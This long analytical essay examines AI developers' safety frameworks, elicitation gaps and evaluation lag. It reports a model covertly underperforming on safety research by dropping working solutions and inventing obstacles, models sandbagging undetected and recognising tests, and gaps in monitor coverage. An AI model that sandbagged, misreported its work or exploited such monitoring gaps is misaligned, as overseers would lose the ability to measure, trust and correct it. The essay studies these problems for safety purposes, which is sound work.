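The alignment goal went worse. Anthropic planned to check its training data against Claude's Constitution, which describes the character and principles it wants its models to have. It also planned to use interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) in its alignment assessments, and to test those assessments thoroughly on models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. It had moderate confidence in checking the training data and in the interpretability work, and high confidence in the rest of the assessments. In October it reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments, but it had not tested its alignment arguments as extensively as it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking the training data, because the check found nothing that existing reviews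 had missed.

Anthropic retired the goal while it reflects on "which goals are most effective for alignment". This fits the difficulty described earlier, that nobody can list the steps to alignment readiness. The roadmap now has dated goals for security, safeguards and policy, but for alignment it has only a continuing plan to keep the public Constitution up to date.

Even the completed goals are mostly steps toward a mitigation. For the study of extreme security, Anthropic built prototypes and tested how much productivity its staff would lose, but did not focus on the matching physical security. It had postponed the first phase by four and a half months to work on more ordinary security improvements, which it expected to do more good. That may have been the right choice, but "broadly achieved" refers only to a study of top-level security, and the company is still far from having security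 at that level.

### What was in place when the threshold came

In its roadmap, Anthropic thought it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research "as soon as early 2027", and expected to have met most of its goals by then. On 10 November 2026, it declared the threshold for automated AI research met because of what it expected from future models. Zinner reports that in an assessment dated one day earlier, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 itself was below the threshold, although the company called this conclusion uncertain.

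Three weeks before the announcement, the roadmap still listed comprehensive monitoring and automated investigation of misuse as unfinished, and Anthropic had just retired the alignment goal. Since the finding concerned future models, the company might still finish its monitoring before those models exist. It has less time if METR is right that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

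*Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, describes monitoring that was still far from complete. One monitor covered a quarter of the exchanges in which Claude's use of common coding tools might have serious effects. For some other internal traffic, the share was 0.2 percent. A second stage of filtering cut false alarms roughly 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine problems. Staff then examined about fifty cases a week by hand. Anthropic acknowledged that a model sufficiently aware of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps.

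thezvi judged that the company was "not that close" to completing the mitigations planned for this threshold, and that they would not be enough even if it did. The first judgement has since become too harsh for the automated attacks, which Anthropic finished in October. The second is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic's own recommendations to the industry demand much more than its plan contains.

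### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind leave to research

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework still commits the company to halting further development if a model reaches the Critical level, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework does not specify these measures, so OpenAI makes no claim about when they will exist. Like Anthropic's old policy, the framework includes an exception. If another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements, provided it says so publicly and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

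A pledge like this is easy to keep while models are far from the Critical level. OpenAI announced its rewrite of the framework two weeks before it confirmed Astra as a Critical model for cyberattacks, so when the pledge first applied, the company already intended to replace the text that contained it.

The Preparedness Framework lists the kinds of claim a developer might use to argue that it has guarded against severe harm from a misaligned model: the model cannot cause such harm by itself, it reliably follows human instructions and values, or it works under oversight that would catch misbehavior. The first claim becomes harder to make as models improve. The other two depend on alignment and monitoring research, for which the framework gives no dates.

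Google DeepMind has set two levels for what it calls instrumental reasoning, a model's ability to scheme towards a goal. At the lower level, the company can no longer rule out that a model without additional safeguards would significantly undermine human control, and it proposes automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. At the higher level, a model could undermine control despite this monitoring, and the company leaves further mitigations to continuing research. A developer could therefore know that its model had reached the higher level but have no adequate mitigation ready.

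DeepMind also distinguished between company plans and industry recommendations before Anthropic did. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it described some mitigations as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other developers did. None of the three companies has unconditionally promised to wait for alignment readiness at the highest levels.

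### How forecasts of alignment have held up

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike said that the team had struggled to get computing power.

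The deadline is July 2027, so the forecast has not strictly failed. But within eleven months of setting it, OpenAI had abandoned the organisation that was meant to meet it, and nobody has shown a solution since. Even if four years was a fair estimate for the scientific work, the forecast assumed that OpenAI would keep staffing and funding that work while competing to build better models.

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei set Anthropic the goal that interpretability could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He would bet on a more complete diagnostic tool, comparable to a medical scanner, within five to ten years. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. On these dates, the more complete tool would probably come years after the systems it was most needed for, and Anthropic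 would meet its 2027 goal only just in time.

Interpretability has progressed since then, and Anthropic now includes evidence from it in its reports on new models, but this does not show that it detects most problems. When Anthropic set its alignment goal in February 2026, it warned that interpretability work on a new frontier model might not be finished before the model's release. In that case, even a method that works would come too late for that model.

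Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its alignment argument mainly on the absence of serious problems. The company claims that severe, pervasive misalignment, which would show up across many situations, is very unlikely to exist without its knowledge. If it did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. thezvi doubts even that, since misalignment that had escaped detection would probably have escaped the safeguards too. The limitations Anthropic lists include that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that relevant abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

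Outside checks on this argument have been limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic has since agreed to give independent evaluators deeper access. Until such access is routine, most of the evidence for an early readiness date will come from the developer that benefits from it.

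### How forecasts of security and safeguards have held up

Published views on top-level security are more pessimistic than any of the roadmap's goals. Karnofsky doubted that Anthropic could have such security within two years without something like a long pause. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks, which are cut off from the outside world, were a feasible path within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". By October it was more hopeful about part of the problem and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Even so, its own estimates put the strongest security after the capabilities that call for it.

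Misuse safeguards have the best record. Anthropic published non-binding plans for its stricter protections in October 2024, including access controls and several layers of classifiers, and activated them seven months later. That same month, it narrowed the security standard they had to meet, so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders among its own staff. Anthropic argued that stolen weights mattered less for the biological threat than a jailbreak available to many users, and it may well be right. But a developer can meet its readiness date by lowering the standard as well as by finishing the work, and the date alone doesn't show which happened.

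In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a large gap in these safeguards. Its classifiers against biological weapons had been off for eleven months on traffic from contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats this as the most serious disclosure in the report. Darth Sahara's (2026) article for the Russian technology site iXBT, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия*, adds that about 50,000 contractors were involved. A software setting meant only for internal use had disabled both the blocking of dangerous content and the logging. Anthropic discovered the fault in April 2026.

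Eleven months before April 2026 was May 2025, when Anthropic activated the protections, so the filters seem to have been missing for these users for almost the whole time that the company considered them in force. Contractors are a much smaller and more identifiable group than the public, and the disclosure is not evidence that any of them sought help with a weapon. But Anthropic's first risk report under the new policy, in February 2026, rated the risk as very low while the fault was still there. The company has since raised that rating to low.

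The forecast of when staff would finish building the filters was good, but it was wrong to assume that the finished filters covered everyone they were supposed to cover. thezvi describes a similar failure in Anthropic's testing, where models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs, and the company noticed only after problems at OpenAI prompted it to look back. If faults like these take months to find, counting a safeguard as ready when it is activated sets the date too early. Alignment faults are likely to be even harder to find, since a model that deceives its developers could actively hide them.

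### Will AI do the work sooner?

The main argument for optimism about readiness is that AI systems will do much of the remaining research. OpenAI's Superalignment plan depended on building an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and running it on a very large scale. Anthropic's automated attacks show that the approach can work, since they did in a day or two what would have taken people weeks or months. But success was easy to check there, because an attack either gets past the classifier or doesn't, and much alignment research has no such test.

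AI also speeds up the work that produces dangerous capabilities. Suppose that, at human speed, a capability is two years away and alignment readiness is five. If AI makes both capability and alignment research three times as fast, the capability arrives in eight months and readiness in twenty. The period without protection shrinks from three years to one, but the capability still comes first. For readiness to come first, AI would have to speed up alignment research more than two and a half times as much as capability research. If it made capability research three times as fast and alignment research only one and a half times as fast, the gap would still be about two years and eight months, and it would begin in eight months instead of two years.

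Anthropic appears to take seriously the possibility that mitigations will not be ready in time. It has committed to publishing a policy framework for the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, or explaining by then why it decided against one. Its reason is that automated research could speed up progress so much that safety measures or governance cannot keep up.

There is also some evidence that AI systems may put less effort into safety research than into other work. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that staff had seen its GPT-6 Astra model drop working solutions and make up obstacles when helping with some safety research. The company then gave Astra matched coding tasks and varied the stated purpose. Astra completed about 16 percent of the graded items when the stated purpose was capabilities research and about 10 percent when it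 was safety research. Astra did not disclose that it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

That ratio comes from one model on one set of coding tasks, and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had essentially no gap. The study therefore does not show that AI would contribute about three-eighths less to safety than to capabilities across all research. The shortfall was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and many of the tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring, gave some grounds for them. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause, so it can't yet say whether the next model will have the same gap.

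The failure of the monitors matters more for forecasting than the size of the gap, because a company that expects AI to bring its readiness date forward has to know how much useful safety work the AI is doing. Anthropic had argued in August that such quiet underperformance across many tasks was likely to be caught or contained in its own models. thezvi agreed for deliberate sabotage, but thought that underperformance from a lack of motivation would be much harder to notice. OpenAI's result fits that worry, though it comes from a different company's model. Safety teams can reduce the problem by giving AI systems tasks with checkable answers, or by repeating work under a neutral description and comparing the results, but both methods take up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

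## How far do tests understate what a model can do?

A test score records what a model did under the conditions testers chose. The elicitation gap is the difference between that result and what the model can do once someone has fully drawn out its abilities. If the gap is large, a developer may believe a dangerous capability is a year away when the model already has it.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it performs well across typical examples of the task. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well, and a prompt is reasonable if it does not itself supply the skill. Asking a model to translate French words as a professional would is reasonable, but pasting a French dictionary into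 the prompt is not. On this definition, a low score cannot prove that a model lacks a skill, because a reasonable prompt that nobody has tried might elicit it.

### Prompts, tools and fine-tuning

Poor prompting is the simplest reason tests understate what a model can do. A model that gets a hard question wrong when it answers at once may get it right when prompted to reason step by step. Missing tools have a similar effect. A model that makes mistakes in long calculations may make none with a calculator. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on examples of the task, can bring out skills that prompting and tools do not.

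These improvements are hard to compare, because ten points on a mathematics test are not equivalent to ten points on a coding test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computing power used in training to raise a test score as much as the improvement does. For example, if giving a model a web browser raises its score on a test as much as training it with five times the computing power would, the gain on that test is 5.

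Most of the surveyed improvements had gains above 5, and some above 20. One small model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar outscored GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing power to train. Fine-tuning for such improvements typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training, so many people besides the developer could afford it.

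In one of their cases, a model writes many solutions to a mathematics problem, and a second model, the verifier, picks the one most likely to be correct. Researchers had been training verifiers to predict whether the final answer was right. When they trained the verifier on human judgements of each step instead, the score rose from 52 to about 60 percent. A model with roughly 200 times the training compute, using the old kind of verifier, scored 72 percent, a gain of 20 points. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the 8-point gain from the new verifier is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

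A figure like this could have justified Anthropic's sixfold buffer. If a model is just below the trigger, the danger point is at six times its effective compute. If someone later discovers an improvement with a gain of 5, the model will perform like one trained with five times the compute and will still be below the danger point. The better verifier's gain of 8 would put the model past that point.

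Anthropic published its policy three months before this paper and chose its fourfold buffer to cover growth between tests, not better elicitation. The buffer would have to be twentyfold to cover both fourfold growth and a fivefold improvement from elicitation. Regular retesting with the best known techniques reduced the problem, because the only new techniques the buffer then had to cover were those discovered between tests. Anthropic also expected that higher safety levels might need a wider buffer because elicitation techniques would keep improving.

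The estimates of individual gains are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and people who invent a technique tend to report the tests on which it does best. For one mathematics test, the logarithmic method gave a gain of 1.2 million, mostly because the method had broken down. Davidson and colleagues also suspected that the gains from several improvements do not simply multiply when combined. Many of the techniques have since become routine, so a competent tester already includes them. The remaining gap comes from techniques that testers leave out or that nobody has invented yet.

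The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods, matched to what potential misusers could do. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers reported about their 2025 models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described measures such as repeated attempts, tools and custom prompts, while Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba mentioned none. Those five may have used some without reporting it, but an outsider has no reason to find a low score from them reassuring.

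### Too little computing time

Testers also limit how much work a model may do on each task, usually by capping its tokens. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how such caps affect a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

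With the lower cap, AISI had found that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, it would take about thirteen months to grow from 2 hours to 14, so a developer that relied on the capped test would date the capability about a year late.

The capped test also makes progress look slower than it is. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of a large token budget. Thirteen months of progress at the capped test's pace would take about eight months at the faster pace. A forecast that extends the capped trend will fall further behind each year.

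The gap can also be measured in the same unit as Anthropic's buffer. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a developer that trains a model with a tenth of the compute can make up the difference by using roughly 25 times as much compute to run it. At that rate, the twentyfold increase from 2.5 to 50 million tokens is worth about eight times as much training compute. This figure is only a guide, because the rate varies between tasks and the benefit of extra tokens eventually levels off. Still, a tight token cap alone could hide a larger gap than a sixfold buffer allows for.

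A fixed token cap lowers scores most on the longest tasks. AISI found that models need thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for one that would take an hour, and billions for one that would take a week. One of its test ranges simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

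Attackers can afford larger token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, puts the average cost of a run at the 50-million-token limit at around $10, and the maximum below $60. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the budget passed 10 million tokens. Larger budgets are expensive mainly for testers, who have to run many tasks several times each. AISI has kept the 2.5-million-token cap for its trend measurements, even though it knows this understates what models can do. Without the cap, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

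Extra computing time does not help everywhere. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual on five public benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
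| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only twelve problems. The usual budgets for the software benchmarks were already generous, which left little to gain. The HealthBench result is the most informative because a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and help little where feedback is weak or absent.

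### Refusals

Safety training can make a model fail a test that it has the knowledge to pass. When the testing company Vals AI examined Claude Fable 5, the model refused nearly all of the biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article by DeepLearning.AI. Vals AI published one set of scores that used answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, wherever Fable refused, and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Under the second method, a model with expert knowledge that refused every question would score the same as one with no knowledge of the subject.

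Anthropic warned about this kind of false negative in its 2023 policy. The usual remedy is to test a version without that training, as Anthropic and OpenAI both report doing. Outsiders who can use only the public version can't do this, so the scores they measure in the most dangerous subjects may be close to meaningless.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well twelve models could distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. A model's score is the chance that it will rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1.

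The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested did better than the company's older ones. The wording of the questions matters, since a set chosen for one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08. All twelve models are now at least a generation old, and if the trend has continued, current models are better at this.

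Li and colleagues measured an ability that models show when asked. A model with this ability may not consider, unprompted, whether a task is real, but there is some evidence that models do. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes an analysis of the model's internal activity. In about 29 percent of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, the analysis found signs that the model suspected it was being tested, mostly without saying so. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that this limited what its own tests could show.

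A model's awareness that it is being tested makes the results less certain, but doesn't reliably push them in one direction. In a capability test, the model might hold back, or it might exploit the test's flaws and score too high. In a test of behaviour, it might act well because someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, would lower a model's scores. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without detection when OpenAI's researchers instructed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI stresses that this evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was following such instructions. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging. The closest case to uninstructed sandbagging is Astra's covert underperformance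 on safety research, which happened during research work rather than in tests of dangerous capabilities. Models can sandbag, but nobody has yet shown that sandbagging has distorted a decision about a threshold.

### Can testers recover a hidden skill?

Researchers can't easily study sandbagging in ordinary models because they don't know how well those models can perform. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this by training models to perform at full strength when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They could then try to recover the skill without the password and compare the result with how well the model performed when given the password.

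Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because each example carries less information. Unlocking one skill often unlocked others, even those behind a different password.

The results were worse when the demonstrations were poor. Models trained on a weaker model's answers outperformed that model but still fell short of their own full ability. Reinforcement learning, in which testers reward good answers without having to write them, could often close much of the gap if the model's first attempts were good enough. The need for good demonstrations is a problem at the highest thresholds, because there may be nobody who can write a correct demonstration for a test of whether a model can outdo the world's leading specialists.

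AISI ran a harder version of the exercise in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team of researchers prepared five models. Two hid skills on certain tests, and three were harmless but had odd habits, such as switching languages, to arouse suspicion. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbagging models, so it classified only one of the five correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right.

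Training was still the most useful method. One correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in both sandbagging models. It also improved some of the harmless models, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been holding back. A developer deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold can use the higher score in either case, because it needs to know what the model can do. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on demonstrations of the test before relying on the result.

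The recommendation rests on a small study in which one team investigated ten models, including those in a practice round. Training on other tasks did not recover the hidden skills, so the demonstrations have to match the test. Skills might also be harder to recover from a model that deliberately held back than from one that researchers had locked with a password. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that if a hidden skill is trivial to recover, success shows only that the skill was badly hidden, and gives little reason to expect the same method to work on a more capable model.

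### Inability or poor elicitation?

A model may fail a test because it lacks the skill, runs out of tokens, refuses the task or deliberately underperforms. Evaluators cannot tell which from the score alone, but they can with other evidence.

The easiest check is to read the transcripts for refusals, broken tools and runs that stopped mid-task. Next, a tester can plot the score against the token budget. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. If the curve has been flat over a long range, more tokens are unlikely to help, although better tools still might.

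Fine-tuning gives stronger evidence. A handful of demonstrations can teach a model the format of an answer but is very unlikely to teach it virology, so a large improvement after a few examples suggests that the model already had the knowledge. If many good demonstrations change nothing, the model probably lacks the ability, though the strength of that evidence depends on how good the demonstrations are.

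Two other methods test for concealment. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports that adding random noise made ordinary models perform worse but sandbagging models perform better. The other method comes from clinical psychology, where examiners use it to detect feigned memory loss. Someone who knows nothing will get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, so someone who gets far fewer right must know the answers to avoid them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models instructed to underperform. The models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so they did not score far below chance. A score at chance level therefore does not rule out sandbagging.

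### When tests overstate the danger

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Many use multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge, when the threshold concerns practical work. A person who can pick the right explanation for a failed experiment from four options may not be able to think of it unprompted, or to repeat the experiment successfully. Errors also accumulate. If a model gives correct advice on 90 percent of steps, a procedure with ten steps that all have to go right will succeed only about 35 percent of the time, unless someone notices and corrects the mistakes.

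Generous scoring can also inflate test results. In 2023, Anthropic counted a task as passed if a model succeeded once in ten tries, reasoning that someone could probably raise a 10 percent success rate quickly. That is sensible for an early warning, but it overstates the model's reliability at the time of the test. McFadyen and colleagues credited a model with the best of its submissions. When they counted only the first or last one, which is closer to real use, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

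Their experiment also shows how much feedback helps. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 percentage points when the model learned after each attempt whether it was right, and 9 points when it did not. Such feedback is more realistic for some crimes than for others. A hacker finds out at once whether an intrusion has worked, but someone growing a pathogen may wait days for a result and then not know which step went wrong.

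### Biology, cyberattacks and automated research

In cybersecurity, the evidence clearly indicates that tests understate what models can do. Models can do much more with larger token budgets, which attackers can afford, and the feedback they get in tests resembles what they would get in an attack. AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results in its simulated 32-step network attack by up to 59 percent. Progress has also been fast. With 10 million tokens, models completed an average of 1.7 steps in August 2024 and 9.8 in February 2026, and McFadyen and colleagues note that a version of Mythos Preview later completed the whole attack. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that the skill carries over to real systems, although a simulated network may be easier to break into than a real one.

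For the biology threshold that concerns novices, tests probably overstate on balance what a model can do, at least when the developer tests a version that does not refuse. Knowledge tests leave out practical skill, and extra computing time helps least with work like laboratory work, where feedback is slow and ambiguous. Anthropic's follow-up research, including a randomised trial, did not find compelling evidence that the risk was high. This is weak support for a conclusion, because failing to find strong evidence of danger does not establish safety. For novel weapons, the evidence does not show which way the tests err.

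Automated research combines the two situations. Much of it is programming, which a model can check by running the code, and short tests understate what a model can do there. In MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing software from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that would have taken an engineer weeks. That ability would not have shown up with ordinary budgets. However, AISI cites METR results suggesting that some software tasks stop benefiting from larger budgets. Research also involves choosing what to investigate and judging whether a result means anything, which no program can score immediately. A model that excels at automatically checked tasks may be much less useful for this other work, so its scores could overstate how close it is to replacing a research staff. The available measurements do not show whether the understatement or the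 overstatement is larger.

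## How late do evaluations arrive?

Evaluation lag is the time between a model gaining a capability and its developer confirming this and acting on it. Even a test that fully drew out a model's abilities would measure them only as they were that day. Training continues while staff read the results, and a stronger model may be in use by the time they act.

The lag builds up in steps. The capability appears during training, staff start using the model, testers evaluate it, managers judge the results, engineers switch on protections, and the company tells the public. Some of these steps overlap, and a company can protect a model before announcing anything. The lag ends for safety purposes when the protections work, but it lasts for outsiders until they learn what happened.

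### From training to public notice

Nobody records when a capability appears, so the first delay can be bounded only from the testing schedule. Under the policy Anthropic followed until February 2026, a full assessment was due after a fourfold rise in effective compute or after six months. At the ninefold annual growth in Anthropic's own example, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month rule would have applied first. At twice that pace, the compute rule would have applied in under four months. A capability that appeared just after one assessment could go unexamined until the next, unless a release brought extra tests.

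Evaluations timed to public release can come too late for dangers that begin inside the company. Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4.6 to its own staff before offering it to customers, as it had with its other frontier models. In August 2026 it disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared more powerful than its best public model and that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A developer that tested models only before release would not have tested Model 2. Anthropic's August risk report narrows this gap by covering unreleased models and describing a review before internal deployment.

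The tests themselves take days to months. In Anthropic's biological weapons trial, participants had two days to draft a plan, and outside experts then graded the plans. Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Opus 4.6. Its February 2026 risk report reused the result from Claude Opus 4, the model that had led Anthropic to activate stricter safeguards nine months earlier. Broader investigations take longer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four companies in a one-month assessment window, and METR's later study of research speed at Anthropic took eleven weeks.

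Judging the results can be quick. OpenAI confirmed Astra as a Critical model two weeks after announcing preliminary evidence about it. Protections usually take longer unless the developer has built them in advance. Anthropic needed several weeks for a classifier that monitors its training environments, and its safeguards against biological misuse became active seven months after it published plans for them.

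Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months. The report published on 14 August covered 24 February to 15 July, according to Enterprise DNA's *Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), so its information was between one and nearly six months old when it came out.

Outside reviews arrive even later. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 within a month, but its reviews of the broader risk reports took at least twice as long.

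| Anthropic's assessment | Published | METR's review | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026 | 12 March | 29 days |
| Automated research, first risk report | February 2026 | 8 May | About ten weeks |
| Misalignment, second risk report | 14 August 2026 | 20 October | 67 days |
| Automated research, second risk report | 14 August 2026 | 5 November | 83 days |

Deeper access explains only part of the delay. The eleven-week study produced the review of automated research in the second report. Jurkovic and colleagues described their misalignment review as "relatively lightweight", but it still appeared more than two months after the report.

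### What five months does to a safety margin

The harm from a delay depends on how fast models are improving. Suppose a capability doubles every four months and a developer takes five months to go from a test to working protections. By then the capability is 2^(5/4), or about 2.4, times what the test measured. If the developer had set its threshold for acting at half the dangerous level, and the test result had just reached that threshold, the model would reach the dangerous level after four months and be 19 percent past it when the protections were ready. A threshold at a third of the dangerous level would have given the developer a little over six months, which is longer than the five it needed.

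The developer needs a margin of at least 2^(L/D), where L is the lag and D is the doubling time. The table gives this minimum for a lag of five months.

| Capability doubles every | Growth during the lag | How long a threefold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.6 times | 11 months |
| 4 months | 2.4 times | 6.3 months |
| 2 months | 5.7 times | 3.2 months |

METR once estimated that the length of tasks models can complete doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's revised figures, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Task length is an imperfect measure of danger, since a model that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as harmful. But the calculation applies to any ability that grows at a steady rate.

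Halving the doubling time squares the margin a developer needs. A framework with a fixed margin therefore detects capabilities later as progress speeds up. A developer can compensate by widening the margin or shortening the lag. With a doubling time of four months, cutting the lag from five months to two reduces the necessary margin from 2.4 to 1.4.

### Tests that every new model passes

The calculation assumes the developer can still measure the capability. A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Suppose equal gains in ability raise the score on a 50-question test from 50 percent to 73, then 88, 95 and 98. The first gain adds 23 points, but the last adds only 3, which is one or two questions and could easily be luck.

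A test can also stop being useful well before models reach its maximum score. Anthropic had a set of research tasks on which a score below 0.6 ruled out that a model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, so the test could no longer rule this out, but it didn't show that the model had reached that level either. Under the same rule, a later model's score of 0.7 or 0.9 would also be inconclusive.

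As early as November 2025, wunan, a LessWrong user, quoted a remark by the researcher Hjalmar Wijk that all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. By August 2026, the company's best task-based tests had saturated and it was noticeably less confident in its verdict on automated research, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). METR had the same difficulty with public models. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

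Harder tests would help, but they take time to build. If a model can already do a day's work, testers need tasks that would take a skilled person weeks, and they need to measure how long people take to do them. Meanwhile, a developer can ask its staff how useful a model is, or track how quickly successive models improve. Anthropic relied on both methods in 2026. Both add to the lag, because staff must use a model before they can judge it, and a change in the rate of improvement becomes clear only over several models.

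### Anthropic's automated-research threshold: February to August 2026

In its February risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. Of its two internal test suites, one was at or near saturation on most tasks, and Opus 4.6 had passed the rule-out threshold on the other. The model still had room to improve on a set of 45 hard software problems, of which it solved an average of 21.

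Anthropic also surveyed 16 technical staff on whether three months of work on the surrounding tools would, more likely than not, turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. It reported that none thought so. They said the model couldn't manage a week of ambiguous work by itself and lacked the context to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent, or doubled output. Anthropic's best estimate was that the pace of improvement had been relatively steady for about a year, but it had low confidence in this.

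METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the survey's small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also criticised Anthropic for relying on the argument that Opus 4.6 was far from fully automating research, since AI could speed research up substantially before it could do the whole job.

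METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own test results and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. Anthropic's rating was probably correct, but the best evidence for it came after the model was in use.

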